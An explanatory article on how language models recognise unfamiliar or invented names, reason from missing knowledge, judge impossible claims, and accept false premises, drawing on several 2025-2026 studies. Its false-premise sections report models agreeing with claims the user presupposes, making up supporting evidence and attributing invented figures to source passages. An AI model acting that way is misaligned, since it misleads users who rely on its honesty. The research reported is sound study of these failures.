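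The researchers also replaced the entity's name in each question with "X" and activated the neuron for that entity. A correct answer was then among the model's five most probable next tokens in 63 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent when they activated a neuron for a different entity. The test covered only 109 questions, all of which the model had already answered correctly with the name present, and the researchers used whichever activation strength worked best for each entity.

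In the list that Yona and colleagues published, some entities share a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy. The causal effects were weaker in the other six models. The study also covered only famous entities, so there may be nothing comparable for a town like Anthon. Still, it gives a concrete example of what a record can be. Norminsk presumably has no such neuron, so a model that worked like both Qwen and Claude 3.5 Haiku would have nothing to suppress its default refusal.

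A model can partially recognize a misspelled name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in Qwen, but "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature in Gemma. These results are compatible because they come from different models and layers. A model could match a misspelled name to the right person early on and still detect later that something about it is unfamiliar.

### Swapping real names for fictional ones

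Known and unknown entities tend to differ in other ways too. For example, people ask different questions about Paris than about Anthon, and a direction that separates the two groups may pick up some of those differences. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) removed most of these differences by changing only the name in each question. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" became "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", a fictional title. They then applied the difference-of-means method to the activations at the end of each question in 64 such pairs to get a direction from real names to fictional ones.

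Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often on questions about both real and fictional names. Subtracting it made the model answer more of the questions about fictional names. A direction computed from unmatched questions had a smaller effect, which supports swapping only the name. The activations for real and fictional names were furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group, at layer 23 of 36.

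The researchers used the same method on ambiguous questions, such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without saying which version. The cosine between the direction for ambiguous questions and the direction for fictional names was only 0.16. The model therefore seems to represent a lack of information about a thing largely separately from ambiguity about which thing the user means. However, steering along the ambiguity direction also changed how often the model abstained on fictional names.

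Itai and colleagues tested two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on questions built the same way as those they used to find the direction. They leave open what the direction represents. Because they measured it at the end of the question, just before the model replies, it could represent a decision to abstain more than the detection of a missing record.

### How often do models go along with invented things?

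A mechanism that stops the model from answering when a name is unfamiliar should also stop it when the name is invented. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured how well this works, using over 60,000 invented terms and entities.

They invented technical terms by cutting up real words and joining the pieces. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They invented names of events, creative works and places by combining a common pattern with a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Battle for" with "Wagner". They then searched for each term or name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources, and discarded any that occurred even once.

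Some questions ask whether the thing exists, and others assume that it does, as in "Where did X take place?" Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as abstaining or not. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not abstain.

Six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. On average they went along with the invented thing 16 percent of the time when the question was whether it existed, and 33 percent of the time when the question was what it meant. The differences between models were much larger, with overall rates from 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Further models answered questions about smaller samples. For invented events, works and places, the hallucination rates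 in percent included the following:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

The row for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the most informative. When asked directly, the model said that fewer than 5 percent of the invented things existed, yet it gave a location for 80 percent of them. It evidently could tell that the names were unfamiliar but did not use this ability when the question assumed that the things existed. With more reasoning, the share it gave a location for fell to 68 percent.

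Larger models were not always more cautious. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. Extra training on specialist text had mixed effects. SaulLM, a legal model, treated invented legal terms as real in 90 percent of questions, compared with 64 percent for the general model it came from. We would expect this if familiar parts of a name can suppress a refusal, as Karpathy's name did. But MedGemma, a medical model, treated invented medical terms as real in only 47 percent of questions, compared with 90 percent for the general model.

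Llama 3.1 8B also tended to abstain on common, real things, so its low rates are less impressive than they look. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 17 percent of them included false or invented information about related things.

The same paper also compared invented names with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across combinations of model, type of question and type of name, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.76 with those on rare names but only 0.32 with those on common names. This fits the work on entity recognition well, because a signal that tracks whether the model can recall facts will respond similarly to an invented battle and to a real one that hardly anybody has written about.

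Some of the items are debatable. "Levamisole dermatitis" is listed as a non-existent term, but it has an obvious meaning, skin inflammation caused by levamisole, and that drug can damage the skin. A model that explains the phrase has invented almost nothing. Few of the items are places, and the strongest models in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, date from 2025. The rates are therefore better evidence of how the form of a question affects the answers than of how often a current assistant would accept Norminsk as real.

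### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

The study from which the Palembang and Norminsk statements come separates fictional places from unfamiliar ones. Dies and colleagues call their method P-StaT, for "Perturbation Stability of Truth". It uses four types of statement about cities:

- true ones, such as "The city of Surat is located in India";
- false ones, such as the statement about Palembang;
- fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean";
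- synthetic ones, such as the statement about Norminsk.

The synthetic names have roughly the same frequencies of letter pairs as real ones, so "Norminsk" looks like the name of a city. To check that the types of statement differ in familiarity, the researchers looked at the probabilities the models gave to their last words. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones.

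The researchers count both fictional and synthetic statements as neither true nor false, and they used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-class probe. They then changed the labels. In one condition, they trained the probe again with Norminsk-type statements labelled as true and checked how many real truths it stopped recognising. The retraction rate is

ρ = (true statements accepted before the change but not after it) / (true statements accepted before)

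For cities, this rate was below 2 percent whether the newly "true" statements were fictional or synthetic.

The researchers ran their test of replies with both synthetic and fictional statements. In this test, 100 statements come before a question about a real city such as Surat. The model could call the statement about the real city true, false, or neither. The median retraction rate across the 21 models was 51 percent after synthetic statements, 27 percent after fictional ones, and 17 percent when the fictional statements were all correct within their own stories.

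These rates measure how often models withdrew their acceptance of true statements, not how often they flagged Norminsk. Because "false" and "neither" both count as a withdrawal, the rates also don't distinguish between a model that came to reject the statement about Surat and one that only suspended judgement.

Dies and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that unfamiliar material makes a model's beliefs less stable. Another explanation uses Ravfogel and colleagues' idea that models track whether the text so far has been accurate. A hundred sentences about places the model has never encountered look like the start of an unreliable document, where the next sentence is more likely to be wrong too. On this account, the model has changed its estimate of what sort of text it is reading, without losing any information about Surat.

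The low rate for the probe isn't conclusive, because new labels change the probe but not the model's activations. The two experiments use the same formula to measure different things.

### The argument from silence

Even if a model reliably detects that it has no record of a city, it is a separate question whether it should conclude that the city does not exist. People face the same question. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) describes a man who was certain that he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He had no memory of a handshake, and he reasoned that he would remember one because it was "not something that one would forget".

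This is an argument from silence, which concludes that a claim is false because one has no record of it and would expect to have one if it were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used its main premise as the title of an essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). The strength of the argument depends on the claim's coverage, which for a language model is the probability that the model would have a record of the claim if it were true.

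Let p be the probability that the claim is true before one takes the missing record into account, and let c be its coverage. If the claim is true, the probability of finding no record is 1 − c. Assume for now that false claims never leave a record, so that the probability of finding none is 1 if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | no record) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

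The same result is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Finding no record multiplies the odds by 1 − c.

Suppose the probability p that a large city exists is 0.5 before checking for a record of it. The probability c that the model would have a record if the city existed might be 0.98. If there is no record, the probability that the city exists falls to 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02, so it almost certainly does not exist. For a hamlet, c might be 0.1, and the probability is 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47, so the missing record hardly matters. For an event after the training cutoff, c is 0 and the probability stays at 0.5.

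A prior of 0.5 is probably too low for most conversations, because people who ask about a place usually have a real one in mind. The table adds the results for a prior of 0.95:

| Claim | Coverage c | Result if p = 0.5 | Result if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large city exists | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| A hamlet exists | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| An event happened after the cutoff | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

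With the higher prior, a model that has no record of a hamlet should still assign a very high probability to its existence, so it should reply "I have no record of that place" rather than "that place does not exist". The second reply is easier to defend for a large city, especially since coverage of large cities is probably even higher than 0.98. With c = 0.999 and p = 0.95, the probability that a city exists when the model has no record of it is back to about 0.02.

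The Norminsk statement contains a second unfamiliar name, Jamoates, in the place where its template normally has a country. There are only about 200 countries and people write constantly about all of them, so the coverage of a country is practically 1. The absence of Jamoates from the training data is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of Norminsk if Jamoates is supposed to be a country, but it adds little if Jamoates is supposed to be a district.

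### Do people and models take coverage into account?

People do, at least roughly, treat not remembering something as evidence that it didn't happen. Gentner and Collins gave 14 students short scenarios and had them rate how likely something was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that she had ever seen a robin. In some versions, they were also told that she did not remember seeing one.

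Across all the scenarios, this information lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. Ratings for memorable things, such as a robin, fell from 2.39 to −0.97, while ratings for less memorable things, such as a wren, fell only from 0.12 to −0.59. The average rating was also lower when the person who could not remember was an expert (−1.46) than when that person was a novice (−0.10). The formula predicts both effects, since important facts and expert memories have higher coverage.

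It is less clear how people estimate how much of a subject they know. In a second experiment, Gentner and Collins tested and rejected the idea that people judge this by how many similar facts come to mind. Under that idea, someone who can name forty Indonesian cities might treat not remembering another as stronger evidence that it does not exist than someone who can name only two.

None of the experiments on language models shows whether a model takes into account how famous a thing would be if it existed. In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found, an unfamiliar name promotes a refusal, but nothing in their map makes that adjustment. The model was suitably cautious about Michael Batkin, since it said that it could not find a record of him rather than that he did not exist, but that caution may just be a habit from post-training. A better test would adapt the scenarios about the niece.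 Researchers could tell a model that an invented name belongs to a national capital, a market town or a hamlet, and see whether its answer changes from "that does not exist" to "I have no record of that" as the place gets smaller.

### When the argument fails

The most common mistake is to overestimate coverage. *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, by Goldberg, describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the decline had received relatively little news coverage. Goldberg contrasts this with a sports fan who hears nothing about a star player's trade and reasonably concludes that it hasn't happened yet. Journalists report such trades at once, but they may never report a gradual improvement.

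For a language model, coverage is a product of several probabilities, and a weakness in any of them lowers the total:

c = P(someone wrote about it) × P(the text was in the training data) × P(the model retained it) × P(the model recalls it for this question)

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With made-up values of 0.99, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9 for a small town, coverage is about 0.51. If p = 0.5, a missing record should lower the probability that the town exists to 0.33. Someone who considered only the first factor, reasoning that people write about every town, would lower it to 0.01.

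The last factor also depends on the wording. A town may have several names, or several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and the model may have learned about it under one the user did not use. The entity cells in Qwen worked for many such variants, but only for very famous people and places.

In a closed world, by contrast, the record is complete, so a statement missing from it is false. Collins, Warnock and colleagues, who proposed the inference from lack of knowledge in the 1970s, discuss the difference between open and closed worlds in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*. A list of United Nations member states is a closed world. Its coverage is 1, so a country missing from it is not a member. A model's training data is always an open world, although it comes close to a closed one for countries and large cities.

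Jung and Gonen treat the names in PhantomBench as non-existent because they never occur in Dolma, and they acknowledge that some may belong to real things that the collection missed. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so it also misses anything named since then. The collection contains 2.3 trillion tokens, so a name's absence is strong evidence that a major battle is made up, but weaker evidence that a small conference or local festival is.

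The formula also assumed that false claims leave no record, which is often wrong. People write about hoaxes, rumours and popular misconceptions in order to correct them. If f is the probability that a false claim would leave a record, finding none multiplies the odds by

(1 − c) / (1 − f)

Silence is evidence against a claim only if c is greater than f. Suppose somebody claims that a brand of bottled water contains no lead. If that is true, hardly anybody will write about it, so c might be 0.1. If it is false, regulators and journalists probably will, so f might be 0.6. Silence then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.69. A model that treated every missing record as a sign of falsehood would wrongly lower the probability of this claim.

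## Is finding a claim absurd the same as finding it false?

Finding a claim absurd is not the same as finding it false. Someone who hears that a neighbour baked a cake inside a freezer can reject the story without knowing what the neighbour did, because freezers do not bake. A language model can also learn what freezers do, so it may have grounds for flagging a statement even when it has learned nothing about the event. But those grounds concern what generally happens, so the statement could still be true if something unusual happened.

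### False, improbable, impossible and nonsensical

Four properties of a claim are easy to confuse:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | The claim does not match the facts | Sydney is the capital of Australia. |
| Improbable | Such things can happen but rarely do | Someone chilled a drink using snow. |
| Impossible | The laws of nature or logic rule it out | Someone baked a cake inside a freezer. |
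| Nonsensical | The words do not describe any event, taken literally | Someone chilled a drink using yesterday. |

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) used the last three examples in *Shades of Zero* to study how people judge such events. They call nonsensical events "inconceivable" because nobody can imagine them, even in a fictional world.

A claim that something impossible happened is false, but most false claims describe nothing impossible. The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia sounds so ordinary that many people believe it, although the capital is Canberra. True claims can also sound absurd. In 1932, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to fight emus, which are large flightless birds.

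Researchers use "plausible" in different ways. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) defines a plausible statement as one that is factually true. By that definition, the emu story is plausible and the claim about Sydney is not, which is the reverse of everyday usage.

### Surprisal

Because a language model computes probabilities for text, the obvious way to measure how strange it finds a claim is to look at those probabilities. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it after the words before it:

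S(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, because 1024 is 2¹⁰. The probabilities of successive words multiply, so their surprisals add. Two successive words with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/1024 have a total surprisal of 3 + 10 = 13 bits.

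Surprisal does contain some information about events. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested which sentence in a pair five models assigned the higher probability. When one sentence described a possible event and the other an impossible one, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models assigned the possible event the higher probability in 96 percent of pairs on average. When the events were likely and unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they assigned the likely event the higher probability in only 78 percent of pairs on average, while people's ratings were higher for the likely event in 95 percent.

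Kauf and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Verbs such as "buy" nearly always have a living subject, and models can easily learn this from text. Text is a worse guide to how often possible events happen, because people write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted, a tendency known as reporting bias. The largest of the five models, with 30 billion parameters, performed best on the unlikely events but still did worse than people.

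### Why surprisal is a poor test of truth

The sentences about the teacher and the laptop contain the same words, which makes their surprisals comparable. Anyone flagging a single claim by its surprisal would have no matching sentence to compare it with and would have to choose a threshold in bits, even though the total depends on much besides the event described.

The simplest problem is length, because every additional word adds to the sum. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the effect of length but not of word choice. Kauf and colleagues found that models gave similar scores to a sentence and its reversed version, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95 depending on the model and the type of sentence. People's ratings of the two versions were not positively correlated. Word choice evidently affected the models' scores more than the event did. Style also affects the scores. People gave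 nearly the same ratings to "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", with a correlation of 0.90 across such pairs, but no model's scores correlated above 0.56.

A high surprisal also does not reveal what is wrong with a sentence. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, started from sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in different ways. "Water cold" breaks a rule of grammar, "cold tears" is a strange thing to want, and "cold laptops" is not something anyone can drink. Changes of all three types raised surprisal in all eight models. In seven of the eight, endings like "cold tears" and endings like "water cold" did not differ significantly. Yet John might really have craved a glass of cold tears, so a sentence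 that could be true surprised the models about as much as one that was not English. (Less common but sensible endings, such as "cold beer", made no significant difference, so not every change of vocabulary matters.)

Topic can even reverse the order. In Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, the impossible sentence stays on topic and the possible one does not:

- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.
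- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.

It is unlikely that an explorer would give a car a parking ticket, but it is impossible for a brake to do so, even though the word "brake" is associated with cars. In pairs like this one, every model tested assigned the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half of the time. Michaelov and colleagues then tested a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at twenty points during training, and none did better than chance. They tested only base models, and only impossibilities in which a lifeless thing does what only a living thing can do.

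Fiction causes the opposite problem by making impossible things easy to predict. Hu and colleagues give the example "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", after which "dragon" is a very probable next word.

The truth probes described earlier may have been trained on statements that differ in strangeness as well as in truth. Azaria and Mitchell made false statements by substituting random properties, and some of the results were implausible. A probe could separate those from true statements without detecting truth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) proposes using the model under test to help choose the false statements. The method calculates each candidate's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so an average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8. It then uses these values to sample falsehoods closer to what the model itself might write.

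*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models perform worse when the correct answer is low-probability text. A model is therefore less likely to give a true answer when that answer is strange, even when nobody is using surprisal as a test of truth.

### How people sort the impossible from the inconceivable

People do not seem to rely on a single scale of likelihood either. Hu and colleagues wrote 70 beginnings of everyday events and gave each one a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. They asked 149 people to sort the completed descriptions into those categories, with the inconceivable category labelled "nonsense". Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

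| Category | Example: washing your hair with … | Responses that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | shampoo | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | detergent | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a rainbow | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | applause | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. For example, people called 36 percent of the improbable events probable and 24 percent of the impossible ones nonsense. That is reasonable, since it is hard to say whether washing your hair with a rainbow breaks a law of physics or just misuses the word "wash".

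The likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events did not differ significantly, although people could usually tell the two apart. One explanation is that they differ in kind. A program that calculates square roots returns an error if its input is the word "dog", and the mind may likewise fail to process "baking a cake inside a sigh", whereas it can process the idea of baking one inside a freezer and reject it. Another explanation is that they differ in degree, with thresholds on a single scale. An improbable event might have a probability of one in a hundred, an impossible one a probability of one in a million, and an inconceivable one a probability of one in a trillion. The ratings count against the simplest version of this idea, but not decisively, because a slider can't show the difference between a millionth and a trillionth.

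Language models produced a more graded result on the same material. In five models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. A much simpler program, which only counted sequences of words in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, did not separate these categories. The models had therefore learned more than which words occur together. These results look better than those of Michaelov and colleagues probably because nobody had designed this material to make topic and possibility conflict.

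### Directions for kinds of event

Even if surprisal reflects many things at once, a model's activations might represent the kind of event separately. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such representations in eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters, using the same four categories and the same sentences.

They began with pairs of sentences that differ only in their endings, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer". As in the work on truth directions, they applied the difference-of-means method to the activations at the final full stop. This gave a direction from impossible to probable events. In each new pair, they counted the sentence that scored higher along this direction as the probable one. They found a direction this way for each of the six pairs of categories, and chose the layer for each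 by testing on held-out sentences.

The important test applied the directions to other people's material. One collection contained biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings, whereas the sentences that had produced the directions broke laws of physics. Another contained the sentences about laptops buying teachers, and a third contained off-topic traps like the parking ticket. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability for every pair of categories in these collections, and sometimes much better. They still worked on the off-topic traps, where probability was systematically misleading. So a model may assign a higher probability to the brake than to the explorer and still have activations that separate the two correctly.

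Results were mixed in the smaller models. In the larger ones, the direction between impossible and inconceivable events was not tested this way, because none of the three collections contained both. Researchers also do not always classify events the same way. Kauf and colleagues call it impossible for a laptop to buy a teacher, while Lepori and colleagues call it inconceivable.

The distinctions appeared in a consistent order from small models to large ones, from early layers to late ones, and from early training to late training. The researchers could first separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children have trouble with that last distinction and tend to call improbable events impossible.

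To compare the models with people, Lepori and colleagues gave each sentence three scores, one for each direction between neighbouring categories. From these they predicted what share of people would choose each category, always leaving out the sentence they were predicting. Some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B show the actual and predicted share of people who thought an event possible:

| Event | People | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
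|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Five hours without sleep | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Five days without sleep | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Five years without sleep | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change from row to row, while those from the directions follow people's opinions quite closely, including their disagreement about five days without sleep. The comparison is slightly unfair, because sentence probability gives one number per sentence and the directions give three. But three random directions, or three directions along which the activations vary a lot, also did worse than these directions.

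Lepori and colleagues added the directions to two smaller models' activations while the models completed sentences, which changed the completions somewhat. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma-2-2B normally continued with "tape measure" or "ruler", but with the push towards impossible events its continuations included "telescope" and "microscope". The unaltered model assigned lower probability to the steered text as the push went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But many continuations were fragments or described ordinary events. Llama-3.2-3B still wrote about people hitting balls with bats when pushed towards the inconceivable. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, so part of the drop in probability may come from the disruption that any large push would cause, and they call this evidence preliminary.

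The sentences describe what an unnamed "someone" did, and people judged whether such a thing could happen, so none of these directions represents truth. A sentence about a cake in an oven would be on the probable side even if the person had never baked anything.

### Contradictions and paradoxes

Logic can also rule out a claim, as it does with a square circle. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested how the small model Gemma 3 4B handles such cases. The study began with 17 philosophical examples and used five versions of each: the original, three rewordings, and a similar statement that makes sense. For the square circle, the sensible version was "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to label each of the 85 statements as one of the following:

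- coherent, meaning that the situation is logically and conceptually consistent;
- a contradiction, meaning that the stated conditions cannot all hold;
- a paradox, meaning an apparent contradiction that arises from something like self-reference, as in "This sentence is false";
- underdetermined, meaning that the statement raises a real question but entails no contradiction.

The model chose the expected label for 47 statements, or 55.3 percent. Its main fault was calling too many statements paradoxes. It used that label 58 times, including for 31 of the 32 real paradoxes, 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. If the three labels other than "coherent" count as one, the model was right 82.4 percent of the time, but always rejecting the statement would have scored 80 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for coherent and incoherent statements,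 was only 0.67.

Lee's probes separated coherent from incoherent statements better than the model's answers did. Lee trained one at each layer and tested it only on examples with no version in its training data. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 at the input to a peak of 0.79 at layer 18 of 34, while classifiers that used only the statement's length or wording reached at most 0.54. The activations therefore seem to contain information about coherence that the model's answers did not fully reflect. Another probe, trained to predict the model's own verdict, reached 0.92 at layer 17, though the model had called only 12 statements coherent.

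These figures are rough because the study used one small model, 17 examples and a single form of question. Every coherent statement was also a control written to resemble an incoherent one, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise controls. Some labels are also debatable. For example, "The previous sentence is false" served as the coherent counterpart of "This sentence is false", but it is puzzling when it stands alone. Lee did not alter the activations, so the study cannot show that the model used what the probe detected.

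The labels are a reminder that incoherence is very different from falsehood. "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" is false, but it describes a consistent situation, so the right label would be "coherent".

### What can a verdict of "absurd" rest on?

When a model has good reason to call a claim absurd, the reason is a regularity it has learned from text, such as that freezers are cold, that people need sleep, or that no figure is both a square and a circle. These regularities still hold after the training cutoff. A model can therefore reject the claim that somebody has just gone five years without sleep as confidently as the same claim about 1990, although it would have no record of the recent case even if it were true. If the model has the regularity right, absurdity is a better reason to reject an impossible claim than a missing record is.

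A language model can't identify an ordinary false claim by checking whether it sounds absurd. Nothing about software companies makes September 1 a more plausible release date for Claude Fable 5.1 than October 1, so a statement with the wrong date sounds as reasonable as one with the right date.

Absurdity and falsehood are easiest to confuse when a claim is improbable. In the formula for the argument from silence, p is the claim's plausibility, meaning its probability before one looks for a record. Suppose that what a model has learned about armies and birds gives the emu story a p of 0.001. Finding a record multiplies the odds by c / f, the claim's coverage divided by the probability that a false claim would leave a record. With c = 0.9 and f = 0.0001, the odds rise from about 0.001 to 9, and the story is 90 percent likely to be true. If the story were set after the model's cutoff, the model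 would have no record of it, and its estimate would stay at 0.001 whether or not the story was true.

Even that estimate would be too low in a conversation, because somebody has brought the story up. People pass on strange events because they are strange, and they may be much more likely to mention this one if it happened. If they are 200 times as likely to mention it if it happened as if it didn't, the odds rise to 0.2 and the probability to about 0.17. The story probably isn't true, but a reply that it never happened would claim far more than the model could know. "That would be very unusual, and I have no record of it" would be accurate even if the story turned out to be one of the true news reports that sound absurd.

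## Why does a model go along with a false claim that it has the knowledge to reject?

A model often goes along with a false claim because the question takes the claim for granted and asks about something else. Such a claim is called a false premise. For example, almost any language model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but when asked "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the same model may give a number without correcting the mistake.

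The London example comes from Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*. They took 25 well-known facts and presented a falsehood about each one to Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, in five ways:

| How the prompt presents the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Takes it for granted | 18 |
| Says that everyone agrees on it | 4 |
| Cites a made-up source for it | 3 |
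| States it as a premise | 3 |
| Asks a leading question | 1 |

The model correctly answered all 20 control questions with true premises. The paper describes the final question as identical in all five versions, but the London example asks for a population, while the other versions go on to ask for the truth. The comparison therefore changes both how the prompt presents the falsehood and what it asks.

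A model probably goes along with a false claim partly because the form of a question affects which replies are likely. "Yes" and "no" are both normal replies to "Is London the capital of France?", so the model's answer can depend on what it has learned about London. The normal reply to a question about population is a number, so the model has to give a different kind of reply to correct a false premise. The premises of most questions are also true, so training a model to predict text does little to make it check them. PhantomBench showed the same pattern with invented things. Some models denied that these things existed and then located them on a map.

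*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an even simpler example, a problem that mentions 14 items but no price. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that nobody could work out the total in dollars. When it added that Jones sells each item for $3, the model answered $42. The model could evidently tell that the price was missing, but the invented price let it complete the calculation. One could defend the answer, since the question introduced the price with "given that", which can signal a supposition. In other tests, however, some models falsely attributed the invented figure to the passage they had been given.

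### How often do recent models challenge false premises?

Two early datasets of questions with false premises, FalseQA and CREPE, appeared in 2023. *MultiHoax* (2025) added questions that require several steps of reasoning to find the false premise.

The largest recent test, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026), varies how strongly a user presupposes a claim. It uses about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, including the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. In the first of five wordings, which is neutral, the user asks the model to verify the claim. In the second, the user says they have heard it, and in the third, that it is widely accepted. In the fourth, the user asks for an article confirming it, and in the fifth, the user demands a report confirming it. Another language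 model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim.

With reasoning switched on, the models rejected these percentages of false claims:

| Model | Neutral | Heard | Widely accepted | Article | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 61.3 | 52.9 |
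| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 29.6 |

The neutral column shows roughly how many of the claims each model can reject when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain the drop from left to right. Across the same wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on true claims rose from 80.3 to 91.4 percent. Its average accuracy over true and false claims fell only from about 82 to 75 percent, so the stronger wordings mostly made it more likely to agree with any claim, true or false. GPT-OSS 20B's average fell from 71 to 55 percent, and a model that always agreed would score 50 percent.

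The results in the last two columns are less serious than they look, because a request for an article confirming a claim is an instruction to write something one-sided, and a model might follow it as it would a request for a debate speech. The "widely accepted" wording is a fairer test, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about eight points. Still, nobody asked the models to make up evidence, which they did in about 12 percent of the 240 failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues read.

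Those models date from 2025. *BullshitBench v2* (petergpt, 2026) tests somewhat newer ones with 100 questions that make no sense. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, a panel of three models sorts the replies into clear pushback, partial challenge and accepted nonsense. In May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partially challenged 39 and accepted the other 27. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from all companies accepted nonsense at least half of the time until the third quarter of 2025, and that Claude models then began pushing back more than 70 percent of the time.

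These scores partly measure how a model responds to nonsense it has detected. In a critique of the benchmark, Ashita Orbis found that it heavily rewards clear refusals to engage, so a model that detects the nonsense but tries to help anyway gets a lower score.

A test made up only of bad questions also cannot reveal how often a model challenges good ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 real questions to chatbots and found false premises in about 13 percent. They used this share to combine a model's average marks, from 1 to 5, on questions with false premises (F) and true ones (T):

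overall score = 0.13 F + 0.87 T

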